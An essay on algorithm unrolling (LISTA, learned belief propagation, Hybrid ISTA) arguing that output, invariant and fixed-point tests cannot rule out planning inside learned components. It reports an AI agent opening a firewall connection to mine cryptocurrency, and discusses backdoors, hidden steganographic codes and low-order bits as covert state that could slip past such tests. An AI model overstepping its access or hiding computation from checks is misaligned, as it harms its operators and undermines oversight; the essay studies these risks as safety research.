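# Why fidelity to a template algorithm cannot rule out goal-directed computation inside learned components

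## What template algorithms, learned slots and fidelity tests are

In algorithm unrolling, also called deep unfolding, a designer lays out the steps of a well-understood algorithm as the layers of a neural network, keeps most of the steps unchanged, and lets training fill in the rest. Engineers use the technique in image restoration, wireless communication and other fields where a good textbook method exists but runs too slowly or models the problem too crudely. The original algorithm is the network's *template algorithm*, and a network built this way is a *structured network*.

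Tests can show that a trained structured network still behaves like its template, but this doesn't establish that the network has no goals. Although the templates are short formulas to which nobody would attribute goals, the tests constrain only what the learned parts return, not how those parts compute it. How much the tests leave open depends on what the learned parts are, and therefore on how the network is built.

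### ISTA and its learned version

The standard example comes from sparse recovery. Take a signal $x$, say a small patch of an image, that mixes a few patterns from a large stock. The task is to work out which patterns went into it and in what amounts. Let the columns of a matrix $D$ hold the patterns and let a vector $z$ hold the amounts, most of them zero. The Lasso problem asks for the $z$ that minimises

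$$F_x(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of $x$. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, and it pushes many of those entries to exactly zero.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the problem by repeating one short step from a start at $z^{(0)} = 0$. Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, write the step as

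$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ST}\left(z^{(t)} - \tfrac{1}{L} D^\top (Dz^{(t)} - x),\ \tfrac{\lambda}{L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ and $\mathrm{ST}(v,u) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\max(|v|-u, 0)$ is soft-thresholding. The inner expression moves $z$ downhill on the reconstruction error with step size $1/L$. Soft-thresholding then pulls every entry towards zero by $\lambda/L$, and any entry smaller than that becomes zero.

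As a one-dimensional example, let $D = 1$, $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, so that $L = 1$. The first step gives $\mathrm{ST}(3, 1) = 2$. The second gives $\mathrm{ST}(2 + 1, 1) = 2$, and the algorithm stays at 2. A state that an iteration maps to itself is a *fixed point*, and this one is also the minimum of the Lasso objective. Halving the step size, and the threshold with it, gives the iterates 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approach the same fixed point more slowly. More generally, Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Unfolding* that such solver settings often have no effect on the answer if the algorithm runs to convergence, but matter a good deal if it stops after a fixed number of steps.

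A fixed number of steps is what a network has. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun observed, in effect, that the inner expression of ISTA is only a matrix times $x$ plus another matrix times $z$, which is what a neural network layer computes anyway. Their learned ISTA, or LISTA, keeps that shape and frees the matrices:

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ST}\left(W_x^{(t)} x + W_z^{(t)} z^{(t)},\ \lambda \beta^{(t)}\right).$$

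With $W_x = D^\top / L$, $W_z = \mathrm{Id} - D^\top D / L$ and $\beta = 1/L$, this is exactly ISTA, but training may produce quite different values. According to *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018), trained networks, usually with 10 to 20 layers, match ISTA's accuracy on new samples from the same distribution in one or two orders of magnitude fewer iterations. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) still uses this example to present unrolling, with one set of learned matrices shared by all layers, while other versions let each layer have its own.

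A *slot* is a place in the template that training fills. LISTA's slots are its two matrices and its threshold. A slot's *interface* consists of the input it receives from the template and the output it returns. For example, the matrix $W_z$ receives the current estimate and returns a vector of the same length, and it has no other connection to the rest of the network.

### Belief propagation and learned messages

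Belief propagation is a template for computing probabilities. It works on a factor graph, which writes a joint distribution over many variables as a product of factors $f_a$, each touching only a few of them. Variables and factors exchange messages along the edges of the graph:

$$\mu_{i \to a}(x_i) = \prod_{c \in N(i)\setminus a} \mu_{c \to i}(x_i), \qquad \mu_{a \to i}(x_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{x}_a \setminus x_i} f_a(\mathbf{x}_a) \prod_{j \in N(a) \setminus i} \mu_{j \to a}(x_j).$$

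In belief propagation, each variable sends each of its factors the product of the messages from its other factors. To reply to a variable, a factor multiplies its own table by the messages from its other variables and sums those variables out. After enough rounds, the normalised product of all messages arriving at a variable estimates that variable's probabilities. These estimates are exact if the graph has no loops. Otherwise they are approximate, or the messages never converge, as Garcia Satorras and Welling explain in *Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs* (2020). Belief propagation on graphs with loops is still good enough to decode error-correcting codes in Wi-Fi.

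Garcia Satorras and Welling put a learned message function into this loop. After every round, a graph neural network (a network that passes learned messages along the edges of a graph) receives the current messages. For each factor-to-variable message, it returns a positive number to multiply the message by and a positive vector to add. Belief propagation then continues with the corrected messages. The network also stores a vector at every node and updates it each round. Belief propagation does not use these vectors. They are *carried state*, which is information that a slot can pass from one call to a later one beyond what the template needs.

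Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, chose a narrower opening. Practitioners often damp belief propagation, which means that they keep a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the old message and the new one, so that messages change less abruptly. Kuck and colleagues replace this multiplication by $\alpha$ with a learned operator $H$:

$$n^{(k)} = \tilde{n}^{(k)} + H\left(n^{(k-1)} - \tilde{n}^{(k)}\right).$$

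Here $\tilde{n}^{(k)}$ is the logarithm of the message that the ordinary update would give. $H$ receives the gaps for all factor-to-variable messages at once and can modify them jointly, so it can represent far more kinds of update than a single fraction can. If $H$ just multiplies by $\alpha$, the update reduces to ordinary damping.

### How much of the algorithm the slots replace

The phrase "a network with the structure of algorithm X" covers very different designs. In one of the most limited, Step-LISTA, Ablin and colleagues keep every matrix of ISTA and learn one step size per layer. Shlezinger and colleagues place this kind of design first in a classification of four. The second kind also learns parameters of the objective itself, such as $\lambda$ or the dictionary, the third adds learned corrections to each update, and the fourth replaces some internal computation of the algorithm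 with a small neural network. Yoon, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks*, go further. Their graph neural networks learn the entire message-passing algorithm and keep little of belief propagation except the graph and the passing of messages along it.

People who build unrolled networks commonly advertise them as interpretable. Shlezinger and colleagues reason that each iteration of a classical solver has a clear mathematical meaning, and that an engineer can watch the intermediate results, which are often steadily better estimates of the answer. They say unfolding combines this transparency with the flexibility of learning. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeats the claim for unrolled networks as a whole, including recent hybrids with Transformers, the architecture behind large language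 models.

The claim seems right for a learned step size, which plays the same part as a hand-tuned one and which anyone can read off. The claim gets weaker as the slots grow. *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021) lists as a drawback of unrolling that learned weights may be less interpretable than the original step, in which every component had a physical meaning. When the slot is a deep network, the template shows only what passes between slots. An engineer can know that a vector is a message from factor 12 to variable 5, and can follow it through every round, without knowing anything about the computation that corrected it.

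### Three fidelity tests

A *fidelity test* checks whether a trained network still matches its template. There are three kinds, and a network can pass one and fail another.

**Reference outputs.** The tester runs the network on a set of inputs and compares its answers with reference answers. The choice of reference matters because the template's answer can differ from the correct one. Kuck and colleagues tested their network on Ising models, grids of interacting two-valued variables from the physics of magnetism, that were small enough for an exact method to give the true normalising constant $Z$. On the 44 test models where ordinary belief propagation converged, the root mean squared error in $\ln Z$ was 7.20 for belief propagation and 0.97 for the network. The network came closer to the exact answers by departing from belief propagation, its template. LISTA has a similar ambiguity. Most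 designers train it to reproduce given target codes, while Ablin and colleagues train theirs to lower the Lasso cost, and they point out that ISTA in general does not converge to the solution of the first problem.

An **invariant** is a property that every step must preserve. One example is that probabilities must sum to one after each round. Another is that renumbering the variables of a factor graph must renumber the answers and change nothing else. Kuck and colleagues prove that their network keeps this second property as long as $H$ treats the nodes alike regardless of their numbering.

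**Fixed points.** A tester can check whether the template's fixed points, the states its update leaves unchanged, are also fixed points of the network, and whether the network has any others. In the one-dimensional Lasso example, the first check means feeding in $z = 2$ and seeing whether 2 comes out. Kuck and colleagues also proved that if zero is the only fixed point of $H$, their network and belief propagation have identical fixed points, whatever else $H$ does.

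Passing a fidelity test by theorem is much stronger than passing by measurement, because the theorem covers every input and every setting of the weights that meets its condition, while the measurement covers only the inputs someone tried. Neither result describes the inside of $H$ beyond the stated condition.

### What would count as a goal

*Goal-directed computation* is computation that represents possible outcomes, ranks them, and selects outputs because of the outcomes they lead to. A learned message function would qualify if it predicted the end state of belief propagation for each of several candidate messages, ranked those end states, and sent the message that led to a highly ranked one. The definition does not require consciousness, ill intent, or goals concerning anything outside the factor graph.

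ISTA minimises a cost, but it does not meet this definition of goal-directed computation, because it never compares two candidate results. Each step uses a formula that directly produces the exact minimum of a simple upper bound on the Lasso objective. Oracle-ISTA, a variant in the paper by Ablin and colleagues, comes closer to meeting the definition. It tries a larger step and checks whether the result has non-zero entries only where the previous estimate had them, a condition under which the cost cannot rise. If the check fails, it takes the ordinary step instead. Since it produces a candidate, inspects it and chooses whether to keep it, a generous reader could call this a very small piece of goal-directed computation. Whether it qualifies matters little here, but the boundary of the definition is unclear, and the "goal" can be entirely harmless.

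Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a broader account of agency in *The Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, an organisation trying to build an AI system without agency. They describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that fits them. Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge. They argue that removing any one pillar substantially reduces the risk. A slot's affordances are the actions its interface allows. A message corrector has very few, at least until someone acts on the final probabilities.

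LawZero's notion of goal-directedness is wider than the definition above. It counts a system as goal-directed if the system breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained in the ordinary way to fit its data does not qualify, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class does. The double-weighted classifier need not represent any outcomes, so it can have a preference in LawZero's sense without goal-directed computation in the narrower sense. The narrower sense is the useful one for the question about templates because it concerns how a slot arrives at its output, which a fidelity test does not observe.

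LawZero's project also shows why someone would want evidence on this point. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that could, among other uses, serve as a guardrail on AI agents. The core of the 2026 version is an estimator that returns probabilities, including the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. If the estimator had goals about what happened next, it could bias its estimates, and the guardrail would be of little use. Fornasiere and colleagues think that neither a randomly initialised network nor the ideal end state has coherent goals, but that optimisation might add goals in between. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls agent-like behaviour that nobody designed "implicit agency". Its cases all involve language models. In one, an AI agent at Alibaba opened a connection out through the company's firewall and used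 company processors to mine cryptocurrency. These cases are weak evidence about a small corrector inside a decoder, but they explain why a designer who intended to build a predictor would still want evidence of having built one.

An estimator of probabilities does the same job as belief propagation, so a designer might well use belief propagation as its template. The fidelity tests would then seem to provide useful evidence that is also easy to gather, since most of them need no access to the inside of the slots.

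### The argument, and two claims it might support

Written out, the argument from fidelity runs as follows.

1. The template algorithm contains no goal-directed computation.
2. The trained network passes the fidelity tests for outputs, invariants and fixed points.
3. A network that passes these tests arrives at its outputs by the same kind of computation as the template.
4. Therefore the network contains no goal-directed computation.

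Premise 1 is easy to accept for ISTA and belief propagation, though Oracle-ISTA is a reason to check it for each new template. Premise 2 has to be established by measurement or proof. The argument depends mostly on Premise 3. This premise needs almost no further support when the slot is a step size, because the designer can see that everything around the number is still ISTA. But if the slot is a deep network with carried state, the template specifies nothing about the slot's interior, so the premise needs separate support.

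The conclusion, the *non-agency claim*, also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that the network contains no goal-directed computation. The weak version is that no change to such a computation, including its removal, would alter the network's output on any input.

Suppose a learned message function contains a sub-network that plans, but a later layer multiplies the result by zero. The strong claim is false of this network, but the weak claim is true. If the planner's result is used instead, and the planner searches for the messages that bring belief propagation to the correct probabilities, both claims are false. The network can still pass every fidelity test, because the search finds the same messages that a faithful formula would have produced. Both claims are also false if the planner sends different messages only on one rare kind of input, and a test on sampled inputs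 will detect the difference only if the sample includes that kind.

The two claims therefore require different evidence. Altering the inside of a slot and watching the outputs gives some evidence about the weak claim. The strong claim requires an argument that covers everything in the slot, used or unused, such as a proof that the slot is too small to hold a planner.

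## What matching reference outputs shows

Comparing outputs is the easiest fidelity test to run. The tester counts how often the network and the template differ by more than an agreed tolerance. The comparison can cover only the final answer or everything a slot returns at its interface. Checking at the interface is much stricter, so it gives the argument from fidelity its strongest support. Even a perfect record there doesn't rule out differences on untested inputs or differences smaller than the tolerance.

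### Inputs that nobody tried

Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent inputs and the slot agrees with the template on all of them. If the slot deviates on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small clinical trials in which no patient has a particular adverse event. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of an adverse event in a trial doesn't imply that the drug never causes it, and the same warning applies to slots.

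After one million clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of deviating calls is about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. A network that runs 20 iterations on a graph of 10,000 nodes, calling its slot once per node per iteration, makes 200,000 calls per query. At 1,000 queries a day it makes 200 million calls, so up to about 600 deviating calls a day remain compatible with the tests. Lowering the bound to one deviating call a day would take about 600 million clean tests.

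The formula also assumes that tests are independent, but calls within a query are not, because they all come from the same input and each iteration starts from what the previous one returned. A tester could collect a million calls by running five queries. The bound is 3 in a million if those calls are treated as independent, but 45% if they are treated as five queries, so almost half of all queries might contain a deviating call. The right bound may be somewhere in between, but nobody can assume it is near the smaller number.

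The tester can get a million independent tests of single calls by taking one random call from each of a million separate queries. At 1,000 real queries a day, collecting a million queries takes about 2.7 years, and collecting 600 million takes more than 1,600 years. In practice the tester will generate artificial queries, so the bound will apply to those and may not hold for real ones.

An average rate also doesn't show how the deviations cluster. Six hundred deviating calls a day could mean one odd message in each of 600 queries, or one query every 333 days in which every call deviates. An isolated odd message may have no effect, because later rounds may pull the state back to the same fixed point. But a query in which the slot departs from the template throughout could return almost anything. Testing whole queries helps, because if a million independent queries contain no deviation, the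 bound allows about one query with a deviation a year. That is excellent for most engineering purposes, but less reassuring if the worry is a slot that departs from the template only when doing so would achieve something, because those occasions could be rarer still.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester can get more out of the same tests by recording how close each one came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers of these models face the same mismatch between a few thousand test queries and billions of real ones. A language model samples its answers at random, so every query has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability, even if the one answer the tester saw was harmless. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log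 p)$, and assume that the score of the worst query in a set of $n$ grows linearly with $\log n$. They then fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to forecast the worst query's score in a much larger set.

One test of the method used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across the tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

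Most slots are deterministic and have no elicitation probability, but a tester could use the size of the gap between slot and template instead. If the largest gap grows slowly and steadily as the tester adds inputs, the tester has some basis for a forecast beyond the rule of three. This should work well for ordinary approximation error, which comes in all sizes, but badly for a slot that switches to different behaviour on one rare kind of input, because inputs close to the ones that trigger the switch may show no unusual gap. Jones and colleagues warn that a small test may miss the extreme tail, and that fitting only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test.

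### Inputs unlike the test inputs

All of these bounds assume that real inputs come from the same distribution as test inputs. Networks trained to imitate textbook algorithms regularly fail when this assumption is false. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) report results for several networks trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. One task was breadth-first search, which explores a graph layer by layer from a starting node and records the neighbour from which it reached each node. The table gives the scores of one baseline, a Pointer Graph Network, averaged over five training runs.

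| Nodes in test graph | Nodes correct | Graphs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0.0% |

The network is indistinguishable from the algorithm on 16-node graphs, but at 1,600 nodes it makes an error somewhere in practically every graph. No amount of testing on 16-node graphs would have revealed these errors.

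The row for 160 nodes also shows that errors cluster in particular graphs or training runs. If errors fell on nodes independently, a network that got 99.6% of nodes right would get about 53% of those graphs entirely right, but the measured figure is 66%.

These failures can be explained without planning, since the network learned something that works on small graphs and doesn't extend to large ones. But they show that a network can score perfectly on one distribution while computing something different from the template. The problem is worse when someone hides behaviour deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give a model hidden behaviour that no efficient test of its outputs will find.

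Some inputs, such as graphs on which belief propagation never converges, have no reference output. A tester can still compare single steps on these graphs but has to leave them out of a test of final answers.

### Differences smaller than the tolerance

A tester can't demand exact agreement. Two correct programs for the same formula often differ in their last digits because they round in a different order, and a learned slot will differ by more than that. So the tester picks a tolerance, say a relative difference of 0.001, and passes everything within it.

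A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. The tolerance of 0.001, which is close to $2^{-10}$, fixes about the first 10 and leaves about 14 free. If the slot returns a message of 64 numbers, each message that passes the test has about $64 \times 14 = 896$ free bits, or 112 bytes, enough for a sentence of about a hundred letters. A tolerance of one in a million would still leave about 4 bits per number, or 256 per message, and few learned slots would pass such a strict test. If the tester compares only final answers, the tolerance doesn't constrain the intermediate messages directly.

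Free bits can carry state between calls, even if the designer gave a slot no such memory and the interface shows none. One call could leave information in the low-order bits for a later call to read, and a slot that planned over several rounds could use this memory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to track it, so its proposed predictor keeps nothing from one query to the next. That rule would not stop information from passing between the iterations of a single query.

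The 896 bits are an upper limit, because bits are useful only if a later slot reads them, and the template's own operations come in between. Belief propagation multiplies the messages arriving at a variable, which mixes their low-order bits. Soft-thresholding sets small entries to zero, which erases any bits they held. Training would have to produce a code that survives these operations. An image-translation network has learned such a code by accident.

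### A code that nobody designed

CycleGAN is a method for turning images of one kind into images of another when the designer has no matching pairs to learn from. It trains two networks together. With aerial photographs and street maps, a network $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and a network $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Training pushes each network towards images that look like genuine maps or photographs. It also penalises

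$$\|GFx - x\| + \|FGy - y\|,$$

the difference between an image and what comes back after a round trip. The hope behind this second term is that $F$ will preserve the content of the photograph in the visible features of the map.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They then had it convert a photograph it had not seen in training into a map, and reconstruct the photograph from that map. The reconstruction was nearly identical to the original, including details that were not visible in the map. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the right places, although the map showed the roof as plain grey.

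When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast in parts of the map that looked blank, they found a faint, fine-grained signal. To test whether $G$ used it, they added noise to the maps of 50 photographs. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did much less damage. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine-grained signal rather than in the part of the map a person would read.

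They could also manipulate the code. They edited a tree into a grass field in two places, recorded how each edit changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. The network $G$ then drew both trees.

Chu and colleagues explain the hidden signal without reference to goals. Many different photographs share one map, because a map omits roof colours and the positions of trees. An ordinary-looking map therefore can't visibly record everything that $G$ needs to reconstruct the photograph accurately. Training required both an ordinary-looking map and an accurate reconstruction, and a hidden signal made both possible. The two networks also adapted to each other. As training went on, ever smaller changes to a map were enough to make $G$ produce a chosen photograph. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, includes the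 case among examples of networks that met a training objective as written but not as intended.

The comparison with CycleGAN has limits. CycleGAN is not a structured network, its hidden signal records a photograph rather than a plan, and its training objective rewarded reconstruction directly. Training an unrolled solver on its final answer creates less pressure to hide information, but some remains whenever a later slot could do better with information that the template's messages don't carry. Giving the slots openly carried state, as Garcia Satorras and Welling did with the vectors at each node, should reduce that pressure. Chu and colleagues similarly suggest adding a fourth channel to CycleGAN's map image to hold the extra information.

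The JPEG result also suggests an easy check. The tester can round every message to about the precision of the tolerance, or add noise of that size, and run the network again. If the answers are just as good, the network was not relying on the low-order bits. Rounding still leaves space for about one bit of extra information per number, instead of 14, because a number near the boundary between two rounded values can round to either one.

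### If the slot equals the template everywhere

Both gaps close if the slot returns exactly what the template's step would return, on every possible input and whatever carried state it holds. The designer could then replace the slot with the template's formula and no output would ever change. Whatever happens inside the slot, no goal in there can move a result away from the template's. This is the best objection to the whole line of doubt about fidelity tests, and the deduction is sound. It establishes the weak non-agency claim in the sense that matters to someone who only uses the outputs. (It doesn't follow that an engineer could cut a planner out of the slot without consequences, because the planner might be the part that works out the template's answer.)

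The safety case for LawZero's predictor uses a similar idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that each query should have one correct probability, so that a perfectly trained predictor cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world. But if a question assumes something with probability zero, every answer satisfies the training objective equally well, and a hidden process could exploit the choice. The proposal therefore rejects such questions. The paper also concedes that a real network will only approximate the correct answers.

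Designers of structured networks mostly don't want exact equality, because they train slots to improve on the hand-built step. If every layer of LISTA equalled a step of ISTA, 16 layers would give exactly what ISTA gives after 16 steps, and LISTA would lose its speed advantage. The network of Kuck and colleagues would likewise lose its accuracy advantage over belief propagation. A slot that matched its template everywhere would be safe in this respect but pointless, except perhaps as a faster implementation of a slow step.

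Tests can establish equality on every input only for very small slots, where every input can be checked. A slot that receives 64 numbers of 32 bits each has $2^{2048}$ possible inputs. For slots too large to check exhaustively, the tester must rely on a sample and the rule of three, unless a proof replaces the tests.

A defender can claim only approximate equality and argue that small deviations are harmless unless they work together. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a version of this argument for LawZero's design, arguing that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They say such patterns are rare among randomly initialised networks and that training never directly rewards them, so training is unlikely to produce one. This seems to me the right kind of argument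 about deviations that tests can't exclude, but it depends on assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, which agreement on a test set doesn't establish. The conclusion also covers only harm above a threshold, so it doesn't rule out goal-directed computation that does no harm.

The strong claim stays open even under exact equality. Soft-thresholding is enough to show why. The value $\mathrm{ST}(v,u)$ is also the number $z$ that minimises

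$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-v)^2 + u|z|.$$

One slot could compute it with the usual formula. Another could try many candidate values of $z$, compute the cost that results from each, and return the one with the lowest cost. For $v = 3$ and $u = 1$, the candidates 1, 2 and 3 cost 3, 2.5 and 3, so the search returns 2, as the formula does. With a fine enough set of candidates, the two slots agree on every input up to rounding. Only the slot that searches meets the definition of goal-directed computation, and comparing outputs could not show which slot that is.

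Trained networks can differ this much too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every input it can receive. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights, then trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull. They describe the two pictures as effectively identical.

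Each neuron's activity over all pixels also forms a picture, so each step of the computation can be seen. The Picbreeder network built the skull from symmetric parts, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's intermediate pictures were a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the skull's symmetry appeared only in the final layer. Changing single weights confirmed the difference. One weight in the Picbreeder network controlled the height of the mouth, while changes to single weights in the trained network only distorted the picture. Two more pictures from the site showed the same contrast.

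Neither skull network plans anything, and three pictures are a small sample. But a tester could inspect these networks' outputs over the entire input space, which nobody can do for a large slot, and the outputs still didn't determine how the networks produced them.

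## What matching invariants and fixed points shows

A designer can often prove fixed points and invariants for every input, whereas agreement on outputs is checked only on samples. How much such a proof reveals about a slot depends on how much freedom the designer gave the slot. Fixed points can narrow a matrix down to a single number, but when the slot is a deep network, designers know how to arrange the steps around it so that the fixed points stay the same for almost anything the network computes.

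### When fixed points determine a layer

The best evidence for the argument from fidelity comes from theorems about LISTA. Imagine a LISTA network with unlimited layers that recovers the true amounts $z^*$ from noiseless signals $x = Dz^*$. It does this for every $z^*$ with bounded entries and at most $s$ non-zero ones, where $s$ is at least 2, and the worst error over all these signals shrinks to zero. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* proves that, as long as the matrices $W_z^{(t)}$ stay bounded, the layers of such a network satisfy

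$$W_z^{(t)} - \left(\mathrm{Id} - W_x^{(t)} D\right) \to 0, \qquad \theta^{(t)} \to 0,$$

where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the threshold of layer $t$. Convergence therefore ties one learned matrix to the other.

The idea of the proof is visible in one dimension. Let $D = 1$, so that $x = z^*$, and take $z^* > 0$. Deep in the network the estimate has settled at $z^*$, so a layer has to return what it received:

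$$z^* = W_z z^* + W_x z^* - \theta.$$

Replacing $z^*$ with $2z^*$ doubles every term except $\theta$. The equation can hold for both signals only if $\theta = 0$, and then $W_z = 1 - W_x$. The full proof repeats this argument for every small set of non-zero entries. In a trained 16-layer network, the thresholds and the gap between the two sides of the coupling both shrank towards zero in the later layers, as the theorem predicts.

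ISTA's own matrices satisfy the coupling as well. Its threshold stays at $\lambda/L$, because ISTA converges to the Lasso solution and not to the true signal. Ablin and colleagues studied that other target and got a much stronger result. They start from layers that already obey the coupling. With a redundant scale factor folded into the matrix $W$, such a layer is

$$\phi(z, x) = \mathrm{ST}\left(z - W^\top (Dz - x),\ \beta\lambda\right).$$

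Suppose the columns of $D$ are distinct and have length one, and every Lasso solution is a fixed point of the layer for every input $x$ whose largest inner product with a column of $D$ is 1 in absolute value. Then $W = \beta D$, so the layer is an ISTA step with step size $\beta$, and nothing else about $W$ can vary.

The example with $D = 1$, $x = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, whose solution is 2, shows why. At $z = 2$ the layer returns $\mathrm{ST}(2 + W, \beta) = 2 + W - \beta$, which equals 2 only if $W = \beta$. In higher dimensions, let $j$ be an entry where the solution $z^*$ is positive. The optimality conditions of the Lasso require $D_j^\top(x - Dz^*) = \lambda$, and the fixed-point condition requires $W_j^\top(x - Dz^*) = \beta\lambda$, so $W_j - \beta D_j$ is perpendicular to the residual $x - Dz^*$. Now choose inputs $x = D_j + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and perpendicular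 to $D_j$. The solution then uses pattern $j$ alone, in the amount $1 - \lambda$, and the residual is $\lambda D_j + \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ varies, these residuals span the whole space, so $W_j - \beta D_j$ must be zero and $W_j = \beta D_j$.

A companion theorem extends this to deep networks by continuity. If the layers' parameters converge and the outputs converge uniformly to Lasso solutions, then the limiting layer satisfies $W = \beta D$. Ablin and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on a dictionary of 20 patterns with 10 numbers each and found that $W$ approached $\beta D$ in the deeper layers. A variant called ALISTA fixes its matrix in advance by a different criterion, so the matrix is not a multiple of $D$. The theorem predicts that ALISTA will fail to converge to Lasso solutions, and it did fail to in their experiments.

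Even here, a network can have the right fixed points without reaching them. With $\beta = 3$, the layer in the one-dimensional example still maps 2 to 2, but a network that starts from 0 goes to 6, then back to 0, and keeps alternating between the two.

The lemma assumes a layer whose formula the designer has already written down in full, apart from the values of its parameters. Given that formula, the fixed points determine which matrix the layer holds. In the main experiments of Ablin and colleagues, they would reduce the matrix's 64 × 256 = 16,384 entries to one number. But the formula only multiplies, subtracts and thresholds, so it has no place for a planner, whatever the fixed points are. The designer's choice of formula settled what kind of computation the layer performs, and a deep network has no such formula.

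### A deep network inside every iteration

Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid ISTA*, set out to remove exactly this restriction while keeping a proof of convergence. In their basic version, each iteration takes the current estimate $z$ through four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
v &= \mathrm{ST}\left(z - \tau D^\top(Dz - x),\ \lambda\tau\right) \\
u &= N(v) \\
w &= \mathrm{ST}\left(u - \tau D^\top(Du - x),\ \lambda\tau\right) \\
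z_{\text{next}} &= \alpha v + (1 - \alpha) w
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is an ordinary ISTA step with step size $\tau$. The second passes the result to the slot, a neural network $N$ with any architecture. The third takes an ISTA step from the slot's output, and the last line mixes the two results.

The guarantee comes from the mixing weight $\alpha$, which has to satisfy

$$\frac{\|u - z\|^2}{\|u - z\|^2 + (1 - 2\tau\delta L)\|v - z\|^2} \le \alpha < 1.$$

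Here $L$ is again the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, $\delta$ is a number between 0.25 and 0.5, and $\tau$ lies between $1/(4\delta L)$ and $1/L$. The further the slot's output is from the current estimate, the closer $\alpha$ has to be to 1, and the less weight that output gets. If the plain step leaves the estimate unchanged ($v = z$), the algorithm sets $\alpha = 1$ and keeps the current estimate.

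In the same one-dimensional problem, starting from $z = 0$ with $\tau = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.4$, the plain step gives $v = \mathrm{ST}(2.1, 0.7) = 1.4$. The table shows the results for two different slot outputs when $\alpha$ is the smallest value the rule permits.

| Slot output $u$ | Smallest $\alpha$ | $w$ | Next estimate | Lasso cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no slot, plain step | – | – | 1.400 | 2.680 |
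| 2 | 0.823 | 2.0 | 1.506 | 2.622 |
| −50 | 0.9997 | −12.2 | 1.395 | 2.683 |

The objective function is 4.5 at the starting point and 2.5 at its minimum. An output of 2, which happens to be the right answer, speeds up the algorithm a little. A step from an absurd output of −50 alone would have raised the function to about 128, but after mixing, that output slows the algorithm by less than half a percent.

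Zheng and colleagues prove that this always works. The plain step lowers the Lasso objective by at least $\|v - z\|^2 / 2\tau$, while the step from the slot's output can raise it by at most $\|u - z\|^2 / 2\tau$. Because the objective is convex, its value at the mixture is at most the corresponding mixture of its values at $u$ and $v$. The rule for $\alpha$ puts enough weight on the plain step for its guaranteed decrease to outweigh the largest possible increase from the other step. The proof uses only the distances of $u$ and $v$ from $z$, so it holds however $N$ computes $u$.

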